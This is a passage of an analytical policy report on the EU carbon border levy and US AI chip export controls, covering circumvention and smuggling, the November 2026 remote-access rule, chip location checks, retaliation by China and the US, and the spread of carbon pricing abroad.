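After 2028, manufacturers could still avoid the charge by processing their goods further, into products it doesn't cover. Fewer should do so with each processing step, because the charge becomes a smaller share of the product's price. The charge on 50 kilograms of steel is €7.50 whether the steel goes into a €100 cabinet or a €2,000 machine, and saving €7.50 is unlikely to justify redesigning the machine.

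### Default values, routing and false data

Importers who lack a plant's own figures can use default values, which can also let them avoid part of the levy. Suppose a country has two steel plants, one emitting 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other 2.5, for an average of 2. If the default equalled the average, importers would declare the cleaner plant's real figure and use the default for the dirtier one. For one tonne of steel from each plant, the EU would charge for 3.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide when the plants had emitted 4.

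The mark-up on steel defaults, which rises to 30% in 2028, solves this by lifting the default to 2.6 tonnes, so that the dirtier plant does better by reporting honestly. The Commission proposed no mark-up for finished goods because it expects verified data to be harder to collect for them, as do S&P Global's analysts. That would spare small manufacturers but leave the loophole open for the new products.

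Defaults differ between countries, so a company may gain by moving the last stage of production to a country with a lower one. The Commission proposed to treat any such artificial adjustment as circumvention. The Council and the Parliament narrowed that to changes made for the "sole purpose" of getting the benefit. Almost any company that moves a production step can also cite wages or freight costs as a reason, so this wording would catch only the most obvious cases.

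The remaining type is outright fraud. A plant can report false emissions, or an importer can split its purchases to stay under the 50-tonne exemption, a practice the Parliament wanted to punish with retroactive charges. Accredited verifiers check the emissions figures, but they usually work for the plant they are checking and, like financial auditors, are tempted to please the client.

Even so, the EU has a considerable advantage because it doesn't have to prove anything about a plant that doesn't report its emissions. If nobody supplies credible data, the importer pays a charge based on default values and the goods still come in.

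### How chips reach barred buyers

Diverted chips usually pass through intermediaries. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers worldwide (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, but they must follow up on warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but arresting one usually requires another government's help.

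In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending controlled Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through the same two countries with false paperwork about the final user. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) recount both cases in *5G CATS* and note that investigators pieced them together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

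The other indictment, also from 2026, accuses three men linked to Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald cite it as a warning about inspections, because the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left.

The Megaspeed case has drawn more attention than any of these cases, but less has been established about it. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

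*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that this executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Critics have attacked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. These are all allegations, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is renting chips to Chinese customers or shipping chips to them, since it would buy the same hardware either way.

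### Why cases undercount, and what the estimates add

The alleged shipments in the Los Angeles case continued for nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025, before anyone faced charges. An indictment in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about earlier years. Prosecutors need records, a defendant they can reach, and proof of what the defendant knew, so a careless reseller in a third country may divert many chips without appearing in any court document.

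The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look. If investigators uncover $300 million of diverted servers in a year, total diversion is $1.5 billion at a 20% detection rate and $15 billion at a 2% rate. The court files don't reveal the detection rate, so a rise in indictments next year could mean more smuggling or more investigators.

Estimates that don't rely on prosecutions are rougher but more useful. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a Financial Times estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia's GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The newspaper based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. At $30,000 a chip, $1 billion would be about 33,000 chips in a quarter, or roughly 130,000 a year.

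The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew on scattered public reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This agrees with the figure for three months in 2025 partly by luck. Those months came just after Washington had stopped sales of the H20, when Chinese buyers had unusual reason to look elsewhere, and the dollar value includes servers as well as chips. The 2024 estimate supports the claim that smuggling is substantial, but its range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

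Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on social media in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies could have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad.

The law has also changed what counts as smuggling. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licence applications for H200-class chips case by case. A shipment that would have been a crime in 2025 may now be licensed, so a fall in detected smuggling would not necessarily mean that China was getting fewer chips.

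### Renting chips abroad

Remote access lets a Chinese company train a model without any chip entering China. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These shares depend on how many chips China has at home, including smuggled ones, so uncertainty about smuggling makes the forecast uncertain too.

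In October 2023 Washington required licences for advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

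None of this rental would appear in a record of violations. Most of the companies involved probably believed they were obeying the law, and until recently their regulator's published advice supported that belief.

### The American rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The Bureau released it on 16 November, and it came into force three days later.

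The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure Washington used for its earlier national caps. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

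The threshold applies to the chips that such customers can use, so a centre with 10,000 H100s could rent them 700 without a licence but not 800. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so two that each rent out 400 H100s to Chinese customers are over the limit.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. A Singapore company with some Chinese shareholders appears not to be, although exporters and data centres still have to investigate direct and indirect ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that renting through an intermediary counts too, and that a data centre's refusal to identify its customers is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping.

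The licence duty can also arise after the sale, for example if a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works on operators that expect to buy the next generation of chips but does little to deter resellers that plan to disappear.

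There is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers. It will be difficult to police because the same chips can also train language models.

The Bureau considers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand prone to diversion, and a separate rule now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to these countries, whoever will use it. Exports are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight describes a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

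The Bureau also tightened the rules for chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they or the designer could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways of showing this. Like the CBAM's default values, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information. It also burdens designers in Israel, a founding partner in Pax Silica, because they cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that makes the presumption easier to rebut.

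Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions as well as a lower status under American export controls. The United States would be using access to its market to protect its supply chokepoint, as Congress did when it barred imports from Toshiba Machine.

The legal basis of the control on renting is uncertain. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for Chinese-owned companies. The Bureau now claims that the 2023 rule already barred some of these rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate renting. The House of Representatives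 has passed the bill, but it is not yet law.

### Checking where a chip is and who uses it

Avellar and Grunewald compare checks that the Bureau, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | People can forge documents |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Costly, and the host can stage a visit |
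| Inspecting by video | Medium | Easier to fake than a visit |
| Asking a buyer to return randomly chosen chips | High | Nobody has used it for export controls |
| Timing a chip's replies to find its location | High | Reveals little before the chip is installed |
| Screening customers before a sale | Medium | Cannot detect a later change of use |
| Auditing how much compute a cloud company rents to whom | Medium | The company has to open its records |

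A trusted server can put an upper limit on its distance from a chip by sending the chip a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs in a way no other chip could. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres to the north.

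A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary internet traffic also delays messages. If the checker allows for such delays, a smuggler can relay messages from farther away, but if it doesn't, honest owners fail the test. The problem is worse near borders. A chip in Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, a distance that adds only 1.5 milliseconds to the reply.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package to make the timing of its replies more regular. In their simulations, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a detour of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Their design cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 kilometres. They simulated one device on an otherwise idle network, and nobody has built the hardware. Chips already in use would not have it.

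Location checks also miss remote access. A rented chip in Malaysia may be in the location listed on its export papers, but enforcers need to know who is logging in to it. Finding out requires auditing cloud companies' customer records, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this work. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the Bureau in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. The Earthmade indictment alone alleges diversion worth two-thirds of that sum.

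They would therefore have exporters pay accredited auditors to do more of the checking, but no accreditation system for chip auditors exists yet. The CBAM already relies on private verifiers, whose number can grow with the volume of trade. A chip auditor would have a harder task, because chips, unlike steel plants, can be moved between visits.

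## The record of retaliation by targeted states

A government that wants a coalition to change its rules has to act openly, unlike companies that evade the rules and try to avoid notice. It usually threatens something the coalition's members value. Threats take little effort. A formal step, such as a public inquiry or a lawsuit, takes more work and can help prepare the legal case for penalties, but only a measure in force raises a price or stops a shipment.

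Governments have mostly responded to carbon charges with threats and formal steps. China has responded to chip controls and other American and Dutch measures with export restrictions that took effect.

| Date | Response to a carbon charge | Kind | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The United States raises the CBAM in trade talks with the EU | Negotiation | A promise of unspecified "flexibilities" |
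| October 2025 | The United States threatens states that vote for a global charge on ship emissions | Threat | A delay of more than a year |
| January 2026 | China promises countermeasures against the CBAM | Threat | No visible change |
| October 2026 | Washington asks companies about enforcement action over the CBAM | Formal step | No visible change |
| December 2026 | China asks companies how it should respond to the CBAM | Formal step | Too early to tell |

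### American pressure on the carbon levy

In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the European Commission took note of American concerns about small and medium-sized companies and promised to "work to provide additional flexibilities" in applying the carbon border levy (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). The EU had already agreed to the higher exemption for small importers that the statement mentioned, so Washington can't claim that exemption as the concession.

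A year later, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, was still objecting to the levy. SteelOrbis' *US ambassador accuses EU of double standard over CBAM and Section 232* (2026) summarizes his argument that it protects European steelmakers much as American steel tariffs protect American ones. He also complained that American exporters have no equivalent domestic carbon price to deduct.

On 8 October 2026 the US Trade Representative requested comments on the levy's current costs, planned expansion and competitive effects, and on "whether and what enforcement action may be appropriate", according to Akin. Companies had until 9 November to reply. An Energy Department laboratory was already studying the levy's effects on American exporters, and C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, had sent the laboratory comments in August.

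A request for comments does not itself impose penalties, which would usually follow an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law behind many American tariffs on Chinese goods. EU negotiators agreed on the expansion anyway, about three weeks after the deadline for comments. The implied threat of enforcement could still affect the details of the deal, because legislators have yet to adopt it.

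### India's claim to the same terms

India chose to bargain. Its trade deal with the EU leaves the levy in place but includes a "forward most-favoured-nation" clause, which lets India ask for any easier terms the EU gives another country under the levy. For example, if the EU let small American mills report their emissions without an accredited verifier, India could claim the same treatment for its own small mills. According to Financial Express' *US probe into EU carbon border tax*, the clause exempts nothing automatically, and any benefit would depend on the products and terms involved.

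The clause may also make the EU less generous to Washington. Most American steel comes from electric furnaces, while Indian mills largely use coal-fired blast furnaces. A concession that cost the EU little for American steel could cost much more once it also had to cover Indian steel.

The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, estimates that the levy will amount to a tax of 20% to 35% on some Indian goods. That range fits the full charge better than the 2026 charge. If steel sells for €600 a tonne, the full charge in the earlier steel example is 25% of the price, while the 2026 charge is 8%.

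### China's threat and its consultation

China's commerce ministry called the levy "unfair" and "discriminatory" on 1 January 2026, the day liability began. It objected mainly to the high default values for Chinese products and to the planned expansion, and promised to take "all necessary measures", according to People's Daily's *China stresses climate cooperation with EU, vows measures against unfair trade rules*.

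The ministry's consultation, opened on 1 December, covers many of the same topics as the American request, including market access, jobs and treatment compared with competitors from third countries. The ministry also invited companies to suggest remedies, according to Global Times' *China seeks public feedback on EU's CBAM, proposed expansion*. Infobae's *China sondeará a sus exportadores sobre el impacto del 'arancel al carbono'* (2026) reports that Beijing had not announced any reprisals when the consultation opened.

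The timing probably has more to do with machinery than with steel. A Chinese chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics exporters has complained about the reporting burden and default values that differ between countries. Its members' industries make many of the products the EU plans to add in 2028, so they have much more at stake in the expansion than in the present levy.

### The charge on shipping emissions

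American threats achieved much more against a carbon charge that had not yet become law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping regulator, had drafted rules that would gradually tighten emissions standards for ship fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. The proceeds would reward low-emission ships and help vulnerable countries. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the rules would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85% of shipping emissions. The charge would cover ships under any flag, so a government could not exempt its ships by staying out of a club.

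IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and met again that October to adopt it. The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports that President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, and that the vote never took place. Members instead voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year, so Washington never had to carry out its threat.

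The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop the framework entirely, but the IMO did not. At the spring meeting, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to a count by University College London researchers in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Since October, five countries had switched back to the framework and ten had moved from abstention to support, while two had gone the other way.

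No binding vote was due at that meeting, so governments could back the framework at less risk. This suggests that the threat had changed some governments' votes more than their preferences, although six months of further talks may also have persuaded some. The threat was not the only obstacle, since Russia and several Gulf states had their own objections to the cost.

Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the State Department claimed success because the IMO agreed to keep discussing alternatives. Adopting the framework takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 110 countries that spoke had all voted in line with their statements, the framework would have needed 74 votes and fallen 15 short.

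Five days of talks in late November 2026 failed to settle the differences. The IMO then extended its committee meeting into 4 December, the day it had set aside for resuming the adjourned session, so any adoption moved into 2027. The rules take effect 16 months after adoption, so they would have started in about February 2027 if members had adopted them in October 2025. If members adopt them in April 2027, the rules would start in August 2028.

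### China's hold on minerals

Chip controls gave Beijing a reason to use the supply chokepoints it held. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for motors, generators and missiles. China produces about 69% of the world's supply and has 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a less reliable source, puts China's share of refining at 91% and of magnet production at 94%. The US Geological Survey put China's share of gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips, at 99% for 2024.

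Under the earlier formula for a withheld input, with an elasticity of 3, losing Chinese supply would make magnets about four times as expensive and gallium ten times. If other producers raised their share of the magnet market from 6% to 15%, magnets would become 2.6 times as expensive instead of four. The elasticity is a guess, and factories could not switch suppliers as smoothly as the formula assumes.

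| Date | Chinese measure | Apparent trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | American and allied chip controls | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Wider American chip controls that month | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | American tariffs | In force |
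| October 2025 | Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, and other new controls | A wider American trade blacklist | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | Ban on exports of Nexperia's chips from China | Dutch intervention in the company | Eased in November 2025 |

China imposed its April 2025 export licensing rules for some rare earths and magnets in response to President Trump's tariffs, so their results are weak evidence of how well retaliation works against chip controls. The rules did more immediate damage than the earlier measures. Ford stopped making one of its SUVs in Chicago for about a week that May because it was short of magnets.

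A licence requirement can work as a partial ban because officials can delay an application without refusing it. It also lets them learn who buys the material and why, which is the kind of surveillance Farrell and Newman describe at network hubs.

### The swap of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export an item if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a $30,000 AI chip, the threshold would be $30. The American threshold for American parts in foreign products is usually 25%.

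President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to back down. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), China suspended the October controls and its stricter rules on mineral exports to the United States, while the United States delayed the Affiliates Rule. The United States also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%.

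China had largely succeeded in returning American export controls to where they stood in early September. The chip controls imposed from 2022 onwards stayed in place, and Trump said Nvidia's Blackwell chips would still not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Washington loosened its rules on the less powerful H20 and H200 chips that year, but the fees it demanded and Nvidia's lost sales gave it reasons to do so besides China's retaliation.

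### When the year ran out

China's suspension of the October controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, the commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce is also due to expire. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January. Ordinary licensing and a prohibition on sales to American military users remain in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

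Between those two announcements, Washington published its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Beijing had warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to a UBS analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker, but it renewed the mineral suspension eight days after the rule's release. The threat of a rare-earth cut-off does not deter every new chip control. China may also be saving its leverage for the January talks, which would explain why it granted two months this time instead of another year. Pressure on China has grown because Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

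The United States is also trying to weaken the counter-chokepoint. In February 2026 its trade representative asked for comments on a binding critical-minerals agreement among like-minded countries that could include minimum prices backed by border measures (Cassidy Levy Kent, *USTR Seeks Input on a Plurilateral Critical Minerals Trade Agreement*, 2026). Without a minimum price, Chinese suppliers can undercut a new refinery before it becomes competitive. If the refinery needs $100 a kilogram to break even and a Chinese supplier sells at $60, a border charge of $40 keeps the refinery in business. Its customers pay for the protection, just as farmers may pay for the EU's carbon levy on fertiliser.

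### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing economic security, and a court in Amsterdam suspended its Chinese chief executive.

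Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* reports that Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips from China on 4 October, causing immediate shortages in the car industry. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70% of the company's shipments had come from one assembly plant in Dongguan, China. Honda halted a car plant in Mexico later that month. Stoppages like this one show that the ban hurt companies far from the dispute, but they are not enough to estimate total losses.

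China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order after talks. But the court's decisions stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control. The ban therefore won a partial Dutch retreat within about seven weeks, faster than any response to the CBAM has achieved one.

The two halves of the company have since become less dependent on each other. Nexperia's European headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese plant, saying the plant had not paid for them. The Chinese unit got wafers elsewhere and announced in March 2026 that it was making its own chips. The European side has been adding capacity outside China, and Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that the company's European side expects deliveries to return gradually to normal during 2026. A second Chinese export ban would therefore probably hurt carmakers less than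 the first.

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. It wants the court to reverse the Dutch measures or give it Nexperia outright. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others in Amsterdam (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In mid-November a Dutch court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had by then lost more than 70% of their value that year (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

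### Tariffs, lawsuits and missing parts

A retaliatory tariff can cost exporters no more than the trade it covers is worth to them. If the United States put a 10% tariff on €1 billion of European machinery, the exporters could keep all their customers by absorbing the €100 million tariff. Withholding an input can cause losses far greater than the input's price. Suppose a factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each selling for €30,000 and containing €10 worth of Nexperia chips. Without the €10,000 worth of chips it needs each day, it loses €30 million of daily output.

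States that charge for market access have mostly risked tariffs and lawsuits from large trading partners, while states that withhold chips have mostly risked losing other inputs. But this pattern is not fixed. President Trump answered the rare-earth controls with a tariff threat, and China could slow rare-earth licences for European companies to fight the CBAM. China has less reason to do so while the levy is small, because every interruption encourages buyers to find other suppliers, as the Nexperia dispute shows. A threat to close a large market loses force more slowly, because exporters cannot easily replace that market.

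Retaliation has worked best against measures that had not fully taken effect. The United States stalled the shipping charge before adoption, and China won a delay to the Affiliates Rule about a month after its announcement. In 2012, the EU gave up charging foreign airlines for intercontinental flights before any had to pay. The CBAM and the main American chip controls are still in force. Washington has extended its controls to remote access, and the EU plans to widen the CBAM from 2028. Once a measure is in force, some companies and officials depend on it, as European steelmakers now depend on the CBAM to protect them from cheaper imports. But there are few cases, and governments may simply postpone the measures they care about least.

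### States that do not retaliate

Nearly all the retaliation in this record comes from the United States and China. Morocco has criticized the CBAM, and Russia has taken it to the WTO, but neither has used trade restrictions to get it changed. Smaller exporters have little to threaten with, since their own tariffs would mostly raise costs at home.

A small state may hold an important place in a supply chain and still be unable to use it to retaliate. Malaysia packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, but foreign companies own many of the factories and could expand elsewhere if the government blocked their exports. Malaysia also wants the American chips that the November 2026 rule now makes harder to buy.

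The public record probably understates how often smaller states resist, because a government that wins a quiet exemption has no reason to announce it. The record also doesn't show whether a government that does not retaliate accepts the measure or dislikes it but fears the consequences of fighting back.

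## Policy and production statistics: whether targets comply or substitute

A government that does not retaliate must either comply with the pressure or work around it. If it faces the EU's carbon levy, it can price carbon at home, which lowers its exporters' bill and serves the EU's climate goal. Its exporters can instead sell their steel in other markets, which avoids the charge without cutting emissions. A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips can learn to make them, which partly defeats the coalition's purpose.

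Counts of policies and products show how far each response has gone. They are much weaker evidence of what caused it, because carbon pricing was already spreading and China was already trying to make its own chips before the pressure began.

### Carbon pricing since the EU announced its levy

The European Commission first announced a border levy in 2019. Seven years later, the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, far below the EU's.

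Most of the recent growth comes from one decision in Beijing. Global coverage rose from 24% to 28% between 2024 and 2025, according to the European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world*. In 2025 China extended its national trading system, previously limited to power stations, to steel, cement and aluminium. ICAP's *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026) puts the addition at 3 billion tonnes, which is about 5.5% of world emissions on its figures. That is more than the whole four-point rise, so either coverage elsewhere fell or the two organizations count differently. (Canada, for one, set its federal fuel charge to zero in April 2025.)

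| Country | Stage of its carbon price | What a steelmaker pays so far |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Pilot in 2026 and 2027 | Nothing until 2028 |
| India | Targets in force for several industries | Nothing, as steel has no targets yet |
| Brazil | Law passed in late 2024, detailed rules still in preparation | Nothing |
| Vietnam | Pilot covering power, steel and cement | Little, as all allowances are free |
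| China | National system extended to steel in 2025 | Little, as allowances are cheap and mostly free |

Türkiye is the clearest case of a country responding to Europe. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Istanbul law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, describes the country's 2025 climate law and 2026 trading regulation as its answer to the EU's climate programme, which includes the levy. But the system is lenient at first. The cap depends on emissions per unit of output, and benchmarks determine each plant's free allowances, according to SteelOrbis' *Turkey's ETS regulation enters into force, setting rules for carbon market*. Haberler's *Türkiye Emisyon Ticaret Sistemi'nde 2026-2027 pilot dönemi belirlendi* (2026) reports that companies first surrender allowances in November 2028, the year auctions begin. A Turkish mill therefore has no carbon price to deduct from the EU's charge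 on steel it ships this year.

India fits the explanation less well. Its new market is already the world's fourth largest by emissions covered, but iron and steel, the goods the EU levy burdens most, have not yet received targets, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*. If the levy were the main motive, steel would be an odd sector to leave until later. ICAP notes that the system grew out of an older Indian energy-efficiency scheme.

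A carbon price can cost companies very little, as it does in China. The average price of a Chinese allowance fell from 96 yuan in 2024 to 62 yuan in 2025, or about €8, according to LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026). Suppose a mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and has to buy allowances for 5% of its emissions. It pays about €0.80 per tonne of steel, which the European importer can subtract from a full charge of about €151. China has extended its system to the industries the levy covers, but this has so far barely reduced the levy on their exports.

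The EU could deduct more from its levy than the carbon price companies actually pay abroad. The Commission released a working draft of the deduction rules on 13 May 2026. According to MIT CEEPR (2026), an energy and environmental policy centre, these rules will determine whether the levy keeps encouraging carbon pricing abroad. Generous deductions would help foreign governments keep the revenue at home, but would also reward carbon pricing systems that charge very little.

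### Did the levy cause the spread?

The main attempt to isolate the levy's effect is *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. It covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and compares countries that depend heavily on selling the covered goods to the EU with those that don't. The more exposed countries moved towards carbon pricing faster after 2019, as expected if the levy matters. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting a carbon price by about 2%.

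The comparison removes influences that affect every country equally, such as the Paris Agreement, but is less good at removing those that affect the EU's neighbours in particular. Serbia, which introduced a carbon tax this year, and Montenegro, which has rewritten its climate law to match EU rules, both want to join the Union and must adopt its climate policies anyway. They also sell much of what they make to the EU, so part of the effect that Bruegel's economists found may come from the prospect of membership.

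They also counted announcements, and as the table shows, a government can announce a carbon price years before any company pays it. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), by two of the same economists, adds that lower-income countries have barely responded, probably because they lack the officials and money to run a carbon market. For those countries, the levy works as a tax they have no practical way to avoid.

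Models avoid the problem of competing causes because the modeller controls everything else. PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) summarizes a simulation by Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz of trade among 43 countries with an EU carbon price of $100 a tonne. Each trading partner either paid the import levy or adopted the carbon price, whichever suited its economy better.

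| Policy | Fall in global emissions, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| EU carbon price alone | 305 |
| With the border levy | 399 |
| With the levy, once trading partners have responded | 691 |

The last step comes from Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All four already had some carbon pricing, and none is among the countries whose new systems attract the most attention. In the model, China would join only at a price below $20 a tonne. Its actual price is well below that, which is consistent with the model but also with the simpler explanation that China set its price for domestic reasons.

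The levy's small size is a reason to doubt that it has large effects. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that it would cost at most 1.2% of any country's exports to the EU, although the cost could be sizeable for iron, steel and aluminium. Few governments would rebuild their tax system to save that much. But a government that already wanted a carbon price can use the levy to argue for one with its steel industry. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum*, which collects individual cases, supports this view. The levy has probably brought some carbon prices forward and steered them towards the covered industries, but there is little sign that it has made them high.

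### Selling the steel somewhere else

An exporter can avoid the EU's charge by selling elsewhere. Suppose a mill sells steel for €600 a tonne in Europe and could get €540 in another market. If it has to absorb the whole charge, it will keep selling to Europe as long as the charge is below €60. For the steel in the earlier example, the charge is about €48 in 2026. At the same certificate price, it passes €60 in 2029 and reaches €151 in 2034 under the EU's schedule for withdrawing free allowances. The mill would therefore sell to Europe through 2028 and then switch to the other market.

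If steel diverted from the EU goes to a buyer who would otherwise have bought from a similar mill, total emissions stay the same. The EU still achieves one of its aims, because dirty imports no longer undercut its steelmakers. Emissions fall only if the lost European sales lead somebody to close or clean up a dirty plant, or if European customers switch to cleaner suppliers that expand to serve them. OECD's *What to expect from the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism* finds that the levy moves EU imports towards more carbon-efficient countries, which reduces carbon leakage. Some of that movement will be resource shuffling.

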